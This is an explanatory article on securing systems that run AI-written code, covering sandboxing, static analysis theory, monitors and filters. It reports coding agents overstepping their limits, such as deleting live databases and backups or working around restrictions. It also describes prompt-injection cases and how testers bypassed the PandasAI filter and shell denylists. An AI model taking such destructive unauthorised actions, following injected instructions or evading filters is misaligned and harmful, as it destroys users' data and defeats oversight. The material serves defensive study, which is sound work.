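# Sandboxing and static analysis as defences for running AI-generated code

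## What can go wrong when a program runs code that a model wrote?

Sandboxing and static analysis are the two main ways to protect a computer that runs AI-generated code. Static analysis inspects the code before it runs, and sandboxing limits what the code can access and how many resources it can use while it runs.

The need to defend against model-written code is fairly new. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs as well as prose. For some years programmers used them as a kind of autocomplete, where the model proposed a few lines and a person decided whether to keep them. Many products now skip that decision and run the model's code at once, often before anybody has read it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI programming tools into six levels of autonomy and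 draws a dividing line where a tool starts to execute actions instead of proposing them. Past that line, a bad line of code can damage the developer's own machine without anyone having accepted it.

### Two settings

Some applications answer questions about data by having a model write a program. When a user types "Which are the top 5 countries by sales?", the application passes the question to a model, runs the Python that the model writes, and shows the result. This design is sensible because a program adds up thousands of rows exactly, and a language model might not. But usually nobody sees the Python. *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, by NVIDIA's security testers, examines a workflow of this kind built on PandasAI, a code library with a vulnerability that let an attacker run their own commands.

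A coding agent has much more freedom. It is a language model running in a loop with tools for editing files and running commands. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. A programmer gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model outputs a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to produce its next request. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that every one that lets the model act for itself can read, search, edit and execute code.

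A coding agent can work for hours, repeating a cycle that OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes as plan, implement, validate and repair. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session may run to hundreds of rounds. Agents are also working unattended for longer stretches, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions.

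Most harnesses ask the user to approve commands before running them, but users usually say yes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approve roughly 93% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate isn't alarming by itself, but Anthropic also found that users pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. Some users switch the prompts off, a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". Reading each prompt carefully may not help either. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains.

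### Inherited permissions

Operating systems normally grant access by account. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the account that started the program may open it, regardless of who wrote the program. A script written by a model therefore has, by default, every permission of the person or server that launched it. On a programmer's laptop, it can access family photographs and the keys to the company's servers as well as the project. On a web server, it can access whatever the application can, which may include other customers' data.

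Model-written code can also read passwords and access keys without exploiting a software bug, because developers often keep them in environment variables, named values that a program normally passes on to every further program it starts. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent with such keys in its environment, where any shell command the agent runs can read them, whether or not the task requires them.

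An agent working in a test environment can destroy live data, as happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database and its backups. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used an access token that the company had intended for a limited function but that had broad permissions across the whole cloud account. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the cloud provider, and that the newest usable backup was three months old. Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding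 systems than on the model, which seems fair, since the same mistake would have done little harm if the token had worked only in staging.

### Four causes of harm

The best catalogue of such accidents comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The counts don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions. A single report can also involve several causes.

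Ordinary mistakes are the most common problem. In 130 of the reports, the model did something other than what the user wanted. Some were slips a tired programmer might make. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that directory.

Other mistakes build up over several reasonable-looking steps. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts how Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code to set up a new website but forgot to supply the file that described his existing cloud set-up. Without it, the agent created duplicates of things he already had. He uploaded the file partway through the clean-up, and the agent followed it, issuing a command to destroy everything the file described, including a second live site with 2.5 years of records. Claude had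 advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Better models still make destructive mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one in July 2026 and destroyed a database that backups only partly restored.

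In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. The model receives the user's request, the project's files and the output of earlier commands as one run of text. Jha and colleagues explain that nothing in that text enforces a separation between instructions and data. The problem is harder in software projects because their documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing the program. Zhong and colleagues count prompt injection in 21 of their reports.

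Models have become much better at resisting attacks. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. But in an internal exercise at the company in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt's steps looked routine, but one told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat them as malicious.

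An agent can also do more than anyone asked, even when there is no attacker and it has understood the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. In the paper's standard example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and a third, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest, but three of the four agent products in the example deleted `.env.old` as well.

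Across 500 scenarios of this sort, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs under three permissive harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and in 0.2% to 4.5% under OpenHands, which pauses for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues laid traps in every scenario, so the rates are surely higher than in daily use, but the traps do not easily explain the gap between harnesses. The software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Newer models still overstep at times. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping when they could not finish a task as given.

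The remaining cause is malicious third-party code. Programmers usually install packages, ready-made software that strangers publish in public registries. Installing or building a package can run scripts that came with it, with the permissions of whoever ran the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project containing a malicious package. The package's script reads the user's private login key and changes the user's shell settings, while the user and the agent see only the build command.

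Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Jha and colleagues cite tests by Spracklen and colleagues in which at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models, and 21.7% of those named by open-source models, were invented. Those models are now old, and current rates may be quite different. Models tend to repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can register a likely one, fill the package with malicious code and wait for a model to recommend it. The attack depends more on this repetition than on the overall rate. An agent that installs its own dependencies may be less likely than a programmer to notice that nobody has heard of the package.

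### Damage now and flaws later

All four causes can do damage while the code runs. Zhong and colleagues found confirmed harm or a working attack in 207 of their reports; 44% of these concerned unwanted writes to files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent.

Generated code can also cause harm later, on another system. Suppose an agent writes the login page for an online shop. The page works, passes its tests and damages nothing on the programmer's laptop, but it inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. Once the page is online, a visitor can type a piece of database code and read other customers' orders. This flaw can arise without anyone attacking the agent. Jha and colleagues argue that models tend to produce code that runs and satisfies the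 literal request, and that requests seldom mention security. They cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, more than 90% of which had at least one vulnerability.

People do not reliably catch these flaws. In an experiment described in the same survey, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group and felt more confident in it, though another study, of C programmers, found a smaller effect. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that came from agents and that projects accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, but it suggests that a person does not always read the code before it goes live.

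Code that does damage while running harms the machine, accounts and data it can reach. A flaw in code that is kept can harm whoever uses the finished software, perhaps months later and on a server that the agent never touched. Wiping the agent's machine does not help a shop that has already published a login page with such a flaw. Checking code for flaws can also miss damage done at run time. A command that deletes a home directory has no security flaw in the usual sense, since it does exactly what its designers intended, and it leaves no code behind to inspect afterwards.

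Static analysis means inspecting code for properties or faults without running it. A tool reads the program's text, typically converts it into a structured map of its statements, and looks for patterns that often indicate problems, such as a visitor's input going into a database command or a password in the source code. A tool that reports likely security flaws this way is called a scanner. Scanners are well suited to finding flaws in kept code, such as the one in the login page, which a scanner can find before the shop publishes the page. To prevent run-time damage, some products also use a filter, which checks code just before execution and rejects or rewrites it if it looks dangerous.

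A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, processes, devices and networks running code can reach. It mainly limits the damage code can do while it runs. If the sandbox contains only a project folder, a command to delete the home directory cannot reach that directory, whether the command came from a mistake, an attacker or an overeager model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates what a model decides from what then reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still run a damaging command if nothing constrains it, and an attacker who has fooled a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. However, even the best sandbox would not fix the flaw in the login page, which would still be there when the page left the sandbox.

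### A sales assistant

A retail company might give its sales staff an AI assistant. A manager uploads a 40,000-row spreadsheet of last quarter's orders and asks which products sold worse than in the quarter before. The assistant's model writes a Python script to find out. The script needs one password, for the company database that holds the earlier orders. Occasionally the assistant also installs a package to read an unusual file format or draw a map.

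The assistant may read the uploaded spreadsheet, look up past orders in the database, install a package that the task requires, and save a table and a chart where the manager can fetch them. It should not open other people's uploads, change anything in the database, send the figures or the password to outsiders, or keep running after it has delivered the answer.

A plain mistake could bring down the server. To compare the quarters, the script has to match rows from two tables of 40,000 rows each. If the model matches them on a column that has the same value in every row, such as the currency, every row in one table pairs with every row in the other. The script then tries to build a table of 1.6 billion rows and uses up all the memory on the machine.

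An attacker could steal the password. The spreadsheet has a column of customer comments, and the model reads a sample of rows to determine what the columns contain. One customer has written that any system processing this file must first send its database password to a certain web address. If the model follows this instruction, the script it writes will send the password. A malicious package could also send the password from its installation script, without misleading the model.

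A script that did no harm when the assistant ran it can become dangerous when it is reused. Suppose the script gives a good answer, and the manager asks the web team to put it on the company's internal sales site, with a box for typing a product name. The script pastes whatever is typed there into its database command, so anyone who can open the page can enter text that changes the command and read or delete whatever the script's database password allows.

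## What can be known about code without running it?

The flaw in the sales assistant's script is there to read in the code before anyone opens the page. Cut down to the part that matters, the script looks like this:

```python
def product_sales(request, db):
    name = request.args["product"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE product = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `lamp` gets the orders for lamps, but typing `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the visitor gets all the orders. This is an SQL injection, named after the language of the database command.

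The simplest static analysis tools search the text for such flaws, and the strongest trace data through a whole program, which takes much longer.

### From text search to taint tracking

A programmer could search the files for `execute(` with grep, a standard tool for finding text. This finds the last line of the function, but it also matches comments and quoted strings, which never run. It misses calls to a function that was renamed on import, and it can miss a call spread over two lines. *Stop grepping code* (2020), from the company behind the widely used scanner Semgrep, gives Python examples of these problems.

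A syntax tree solves most of this. A parser works out the program's grammar and turns the text into a tree of nested parts. For `product_sales`, the tree has a function at the top, with two assignments and a return below it. The return contains a call to a method named `execute`, with the variable `query` as its argument. The tree leaves out comments and line breaks. A rule can then match any call to `execute` whose first argument isn't a fixed string. Bandit, a common Python scanner, works on syntax trees (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, 2026). Semgrep parses the rule as well as the program and looks for places where the two trees match. Its rules can also require the same variable to appear in two places, which would connect the line that builds `query` with the line that uses it.

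But a tree does not show where a value came from. If the programmer replaced the visitor's input with the fixed word "lamp", the function would be harmless and the rule would still flag it.

Data-flow analysis tracks where values can go in a program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for its CodeQL scanner, describes a graph in which each node is something that holds a value when the program runs and each edge is a route a value could take. In `product_sales`, one route leads from `request.args["product"]` to `name`, into the joined-up string, then to `query` and into `execute`. Ordinary data-flow analysis would not connect `name` to `query`, because it follows only values that stay the same and `query` is a longer string than `name`. Taint tracking also follows values derived from other values. In GitHub's example, `y = x + 1`, `y` counts as untrusted if `x` comes from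 an untrusted person.

The writer of a taint rule must specify where untrusted data enters (the sources) and where it could do damage (the sinks). Semgrep's *Taint analysis* adds sanitisers, steps that make the data safe. Semgrep reports any route from a source to a sink that does not pass through a sanitiser.

The usual fix for this flaw is `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE product = ?", [name])`. The command is now a fixed string and the visitor's text is passed separately, so the database treats that text only as a value. The table shows how three simple rules would handle the original function and some variations. The text rule searches for `execute(`, the tree rule is the one described above, and the taint rule looks for routes from `request.args` to the first argument of `execute`.

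| Version of the function | Text search | Syntax tree | Taint tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written (flawed) | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |
| `execute(` appears only in a comment (harmless) | False alarm | Silent | Silent |
| `name` is always "lamp" (harmless) | False alarm | False alarm | Silent |
| Repaired with `?` (harmless) | False alarm | Silent | Silent |
| Method name comes from a settings file: `getattr(db, settings["method"])(query)` (flawed) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

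Taint tracking gets slower in larger programs. If the programmer moved the string-building into a helper function, the tool would have to follow the data from one function into another. GitHub calls this global data flow and advises people to write narrower queries when they use it, because it takes far more time and memory than analysing a single function. Many teams also write their own sanitisers, functions that clean up input, and a tool that does not recognise one will report a flaw the team has already dealt with.

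### Soundness and completeness

Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, defines the two standard measures of an analyser in Communications of the ACM. An analysis is sound if it reports all errors (no false negatives) and complete if it reports only errors (no false positives). Either is easy to achieve alone, because an analyser that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

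The definitions depend on what counts as an error. Suppose an analyser wrongly concludes that some code can never run. If it is a style checker, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it is part of a compiler that deletes unreachable code, Meyer points out, the same mistake makes it unsound, because the compiler will delete something the program needs. Security rules have this problem too. One Semgrep rule warns about web servers that accept connections on every network address. This makes sense for a test server on a laptop, but Lunghi and colleagues used a set of programming tasks whose specification required this setting.

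Few practical tools are fully sound or fully complete, so people measure how close they come. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, c / (c + f), where c is the number of flaws caught and f is the number of false alarms. Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports, c / (c + m), where m is the number missed. If a scanner flags 50 lines, 10 of them correctly, and misses 5 other flaws, its precision is 20% and its recall is 67%.

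Meyer considers soundness more important in principle, since a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. But he says false alarms make an analyser useless in practice, because people stop reading its output. Users of coding agents respond to approval prompts in much the same way. The right balance probably depends on the job. A check meant to keep malicious code from running must catch nearly all of it, but a tool that comments on a colleague's pull request can miss some errors if that keeps false alarms rare.

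### Rice's theorem

No analyser can be sound and complete for every program and also guarantee an answer. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis. The theorem concerns what a program does when it runs, not how its text looks. Rice showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

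The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and an input and always determine whether the program will eventually stop. Now imagine a perfect checker called `leaks`, which takes any program and always answers correctly whether it would ever send out the database password. Pick any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program *t* that does the following:

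1. Simulate *a* on input *i*, discarding anything that *a* tries to send.
2. Send out the database password.

If *a* halts on input *i*, *t* reaches step 2 and leaks the password, but if *a* runs forever, *t* leaks nothing. So `leaks(t)` returns "yes" exactly when *a* halts on *i*. Nobody needs to run *t*, because the checker only needs its code. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

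The argument also works if any other non-trivial behaviour replaces passwords in step 2. (If a program that runs forever already counts as having the property, the argument uses the opposite property.) In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider apply the same reasoning to security and show that guaranteeing in advance that an arbitrary program will never perform some forbidden action is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

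Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a tool may still give correct answers about a great many of them. Meyer mentions analysers that can establish whether programs terminate for very large classes of programs, particularly when programmers supply hints. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, so a tool can always determine whether a script contains the word `eval`.

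Automated reasoning about software generally has to settle for approximate answers, according to *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach's university lecture notes. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, but Hamlen and colleagues note that a checker could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. Every program it accepts does stop, though it also rejects harmless programs that need 101 steps.

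A checker can answer the 100-step question exactly by trying every possible input, because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps. This is far from practical, since even with only two possible symbols there would be about 10^30 inputs to try.

Another option is to restrict the language, so that nobody can write the programs that cause trouble.

### Why Python and shell are hard to analyse

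Coding agents and data assistants rely heavily on Python and shell commands, and both languages postpone a great deal until the program runs.

Python looks up names when a line runs, so another part of the program may have replaced `db.execute` by the time it is called. A program can also compute a name as it runs. The expression `getattr(os, "sys" + "tem")` fetches `os.system`, a function that runs shell commands, although the text `os.system` appears nowhere in the script. GitHub lists behaviour that is determined only at run time among the main obstacles to an accurate data-flow graph.

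Python's `exec` function can also run a string as a program. The string may come from a file, a web page or a scrambled block of characters that the script decodes first. An analyser can then find the call to `exec` but can't read the program it will run.

A script can reach a forbidden module through another module that imports it. For example, a check might reject any script that contains `import os`, but the standard module `shutil`, which copies and moves files, also imports `os`. A script can therefore import `shutil` and call `shutil.os.system`. Several other standard modules expose `os` in the same way, and a check that blocks them one by one has to account for every package on the machine.

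Before running a command, the shell replaces variables with their values, wildcards with matching file names and embedded commands with their output, so what runs can differ from what someone read. The command `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*` empties a build folder if the variable `BUILD` contains the folder's path. If `BUILD` is empty, the same command tries to delete everything the user can delete, starting from the top of the file system. Installation guides often give users a command that downloads a script and feeds it straight to the shell. When a filter checks that command, the script's author may not yet have written the version that will run.

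Makers of analysis tools usually ignore the language features that are hardest to analyse. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by researchers in the field, says that its authors know of no realistic whole-program tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices. A typical tool considers all the possible behaviours of ordinary code but treats `eval`, which runs a string as code much as `exec` does, as having no effect unless the tool can work out the string beforehand. The manifesto calls such tools "soundy". Semgrep's *data flow overview* acknowledges that the scanner ignores what `eval`-like functions do to the program and offers no guarantee of soundness.

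Tool makers have a good reason to ignore `eval`. A sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` might do anything, so it would produce a warning on almost every line after the first `eval`. The manifesto argues that most users can tolerate some unsoundness, which is surely right for finding honest mistakes. Unsoundness is a much bigger problem when the code may be malicious. Ordinary programmers have no reason to hide flaws behind `eval`, but an attacker who can influence the code, through a prompt injection or a poisoned package, can put the harmful part in code that the documentation says the scanner does not analyse.

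### What a monitor can enforce

A sandbox can block a script when it tries to open somebody else's upload, without having to predict this in advance. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules this approach can enforce. He studied execution monitors, which watch a program's steps as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These include firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems and hardware.

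Schneider describes a program by the set of all runs it could produce, since the same program does different things with different inputs. Write *Π* for that set, *P* for the rule, and *p* for a yes-or-no test on a single run. A monitor can enforce *P* only if three conditions hold:

- *P*(*Π*) is true exactly when *p*(*σ*) is true for every run *σ* in *Π*. The monitor has only the present run to go on, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
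- If *p* is false for an unfinished run *τ*, it stays false however *τ* continues. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot overlook a violation in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- If *p*(*σ*) is false, then *p* is already false for the first *i* steps of *σ*, for some finite number *i*. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to step in.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. One example is "The script never opens another user's upload." The rule "The script eventually delivers its chart" is not a safety property, because the chart might still arrive however long the manager has waited. In Schneider's example from online shopping, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver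 them.

To enforce a safety property, a monitor only needs to track what has happened so far. Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state, where it permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the "file read" state, where it permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

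The monitor works only if it detects every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deep in the system. The monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor.

### Comparing analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later compared monitors, static analysis and program rewriting, in which a tool alters the program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule. They classified the rules each method can enforce by how hard those rules are to compute.

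| Method | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Decidable rules: an algorithm always answers yes or no | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitoring | Rules that are both co-recursively enumerable (coRE) and enforceable by rewriting | The program never writes to the boot sector |
| Program rewriting | A class that matches no level of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

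A rule is coRE if an algorithm can detect, in finite time, any program that breaks it, though the algorithm may run forever on a program that obeys it. One example is a rule that programs must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. A search through all the possible runs of a program will eventually find such a write if there is one, but may never end if there is none, so static analysis cannot determine for every program whether it obeys the rule. A monitor does not need to search, because it can wait for the program to attempt the write.

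Earlier work had equated the coRE rules with the rules that monitors can enforce. Hamlen and colleagues showed that monitors cannot enforce some coRE rules, because a monitor must also be able to intervene in time. For example, a monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce the rule that a program must never stop. They also describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished with the resource, and the service lends it to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can recognise that the announcement was false, but by then two programs have the resource.

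A tool that rewrites programs to enforce a rule must always produce a program that obeys it. If the original program already obeyed the rule, the new one must be equivalent to it, which usually means that the two behave alike. Which rules the tool can enforce depends on the exact definition of equivalence. Rewriting can enforce more rules than one might expect because the tool never has to determine whether the original program was dangerous.

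In theory, a monitor can enforce every rule that static analysis can, because it could carry out the same analysis just as the program starts. But Hamlen and colleagues note that monitors usually slow programs down, and that a monitor may not discover a violation until the program is partway through its work, leaving something to undo. The theoretical result also depends on the monitor being able to examine the program's full text. Real monitors in operating systems hardly use the text and look at one operation at a time, so a scanner with the source code may be able to enforce rules that they can't.

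Monitors can also do more if they don't have to decide at once. Hamlen and colleagues discuss edit automata, which can hold back a program's actions or insert others. If every run is guaranteed to end, an edit automaton can hold back all actions until the program finishes, then examine the whole run and release or discard them. A practical version of this idea is to have an agent work on a copy of a project and check its changes before they reach the original.

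### Why secrets escape a monitor

A monitor can prevent a script from opening the file that contains a password. Letting the script use the password without leaking anything about it is much harder. Suppose the script ends by printing "ready" if the password begins with a letter from A to M, and "done" otherwise. In any single run, the monitor records one harmless word. That word reveals something about the password only because a different password could have produced the other word in a run that never took place.

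No test that looks at one run at a time can distinguish programs that keep a secret from programs that leak it. Suppose a secret *x* and an output *y* can each be 0 or 1. Program A can produce all four combinations, so *y* reveals nothing about *x*. Program B produces only the runs in which *x* and *y* are equal, so anyone who sees *y* learns the secret. Every run of B is also a possible run of A, so a test that accepts all of A's runs must accept all of B's. Secrecy is a property of the whole set of runs, so it fails Schneider's first condition.

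Monitors that protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, such as the ban on sending after reading a file. If the program cannot send anything, it cannot send the secret. But this rule would also block the sales assistant, which has to read the manager's spreadsheet and then send a query to the company database to do its job.

Rewriting the program can sometimes get round this. In the secret-file example, an administrator wants to keep untrusted programs from learning that a certain file exists. A monitor cannot enforce this, even by running the program both with and without the file and comparing the runs. The runs might match overall but not step by step, and the monitor could wait forever for one to catch up. A rewriting tool can change the program so that any directory listing it requests leaves out the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting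 to the file, and doesn't change its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway. A sandbox can get the same result without changing the program by hiding the file from it.

### Languages made for checking

Checking code before it runs can give firm guarantees if the checker is allowed to reject any program that is hard to analyse. Designers have used this approach for untrusted code that needs to run fast.

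WebAssembly, an instruction format for running programs in browsers and increasingly on servers, is the most widespread example. Before an engine runs a WebAssembly module, it validates the module in a single pass. Each instruction has a fixed type, so integer addition always takes two integers from the top of a stack and puts one back. Jumps can lead only to marked points in the surrounding code. The validator can therefore determine what kinds of values will be on the stack at every point without working out what the program does. A module that passes cannot jump to an arbitrary address. The engine still has to enforce the limits of the module's memory during the run, because the locations the module accesses depend on values that are unknown until then.

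The Linux kernel uses a stricter check. It allows administrators to load small eBPF programs, typically to filter network traffic or measure performance. These run inside the kernel, where one bad memory write could compromise the whole machine. As each program loads, a verifier follows the possible paths through the code, tracks the range of values each variable could have, and rejects the program if any memory access might fall outside the permitted area. At first it rejected all programs with loops, but since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can show will end. Because the verifier rejects code it can't show is safe, it also rejects some harmless code, and programmers complain that they have to rearrange this code until it passes.

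Google's Native Client, which the company has since dropped in favour of WebAssembly, let the Chrome browser run ordinary machine code from websites. It built on software-based fault isolation, an older technique that Schneider describes, in which a tool inserts instructions that check or adjust memory addresses before the program uses them. Machine code for common PC processors is hard to check because its instructions vary in length, so a program that jumps into the middle of one can run different instructions from the ones that were checked. Native Client therefore required code to come in 32-byte blocks, with no instruction crossing between blocks, and allowed computed jumps only to the start of a block. A validator on the user's computer rejected code that broke these rules.

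With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a mathematical proof, in a form that a computer can check, that the program obeys the recipient's rule. The recipient checks the proof and then runs the program without monitoring it. The supplier does most of the work, because proofs can be very hard to find but are routine to check. Hamlen and colleagues explain that a rule that is undecidable for programs alone can become decidable for programs that come with proofs. Early versions required people to write the proofs by hand, but for some rules a compiler can produce them automatically.

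All these guarantees depend on the checker being correct. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul took over a Linux machine at a hacking contest by exploiting a mistake in how the eBPF verifier tracked the range of certain 32-bit values. The mistake led the verifier to accept a program that could read and write kernel memory. By default, several Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. WebAssembly engines have also had bugs in the compilers that turn validated modules into machine code. A checker can itself be proved correct. In 2012 Greg Morrisett, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, and his colleagues built a replacement for the Native Client checker and wrote a machine-checked proof that it was correct.

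Proof-carrying code seems well suited to language models because the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. A model can write both a program and a proof, and the checker will reject the proof if it is wrong. Several research groups published benchmarks for this task in 2025, and models have become much better at formal proof since then.

The harder part may be stating what to prove. WebAssembly validation checks types and jumps, so a compiled version of `product_sales` would pass it and still expose everyone's orders. To rule that out, somebody would have to formally define what it means for a visitor's text to change a database command, covering every route by which text can reach the database. If the definition missed a route, a proof based on it would still pass the checker.

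## How well do filters stop harmful code before it runs?

Filters stop many ordinary mistakes, but someone who knows how a filter works can often get around it. Filters check code just before it runs, usually Python or shell commands that come with no proof of safety. Simple filters compare the code with a list of forbidden names or commands. Others send each command to a person or a second language model for review. In Anthropic's tests, the model caught far more harmful commands than people did, though outside researchers have found kinds of harm that it mostly misses.

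### The PandasAI filter

The PandasAI library answers questions about a table by running model-written Python. A user might prompt the model to write harmful code, so the library checked the code and restricted dangerous operations. During a routine review of an internal analytics tool, NVIDIA's testers bypassed this check with specially worded prompts and showed that they could run their own commands.

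The filter allowed certain libraries needed for data analysis. The testers' code named only those libraries, but used them to reach forbidden functions in the modules those libraries import, much as a script can reach `os` through `shutil`. The testers also encoded part of the code so that the forbidden words did not appear in the text the filter examined. In one demonstration, the generated code added an entry to a list of permitted names, which was an ordinary Python object within the code's reach. This violates Schneider's condition that a program must not be able to tamper with its monitor.

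Repairs were slow and incomplete. An outside researcher publicly reported a first problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released fixes about three weeks later. On 20 November 2024 they confirmed, through the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, that they had dealt with the original demonstration. Five days later NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that still worked. CERT/CC catalogued the vulnerability as CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025, almost two years after the first report.

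The fixes closed particular routes, but anything that the trusted libraries import could provide another, and so could any new version of those libraries. The maintainers later added a check in which a language model judges the code, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to get round the language model check as well. It recommends relying on a sandbox and keeping filters as an extra layer.

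### Deny, allow and ask

Coding agents have a similar problem with shell commands, which most of them sort into three categories. The harness first rejects any command that matches a rule on a denylist. If a remaining command is on the allowlist, it runs without asking. Everything else falls into an "ask" category, where the user or a model decides. Users can edit both lists and often store them in a settings file alongside the project's code.

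A denylist rule matches the text of a command, regardless of what the command would do. One public project has six rules, each forbidding a common command for displaying or searching text, such as `cat` or `head`, on files with `.env` in their names. Such files often hold passwords, so the author evidently wanted to stop the agent from printing them. But an ordinary Linux machine has many other programs that can print a file.

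Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how common such gaps are. They collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules, that people had written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. People had rarely written down what they wanted their lists to prevent, so Chen and Lin inferred it from the rules. If a list blocked one way of doing something, they assumed its author wanted to block every way of doing it. For example, they assumed that someone who wrote a rule against `cat` on password files wanted to stop the agent from reading those files.

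The next step was to find out what every command on a standard Linux system can do. A language model read each command's documentation and proposed ways to use it for seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owners. Models make mistakes, so Chen and Lin ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked the result. To test reading, for instance, they put a random marker in a file and looked for it in the command's output. If a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. A list counted as incomplete for an operation if it blocked one command that performs the operation but allowed another.

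Between 69.0% and 98.6% of lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. Lists from popular projects were somewhat more likely to be complete for some operations, but even in the best group more than 44% had a gap. Anthropic's Claude Code has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, which it uses to prevent a user's allowlist from permitting them. Chen and Lin found that a standard program was missing from this list and reported it to Anthropic.

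Completing a list of blocked commands would be a lot of work. Preventing file reading would require adding 217 commands on average. Closing the gaps for every operation that a list covers would require 180 on average and as many as 603. A few operations are easier to block, such as changing a file's permissions, which needs only about three more rules. Blocking hundreds of commands would also stop the agent from using many that it needs for ordinary work.

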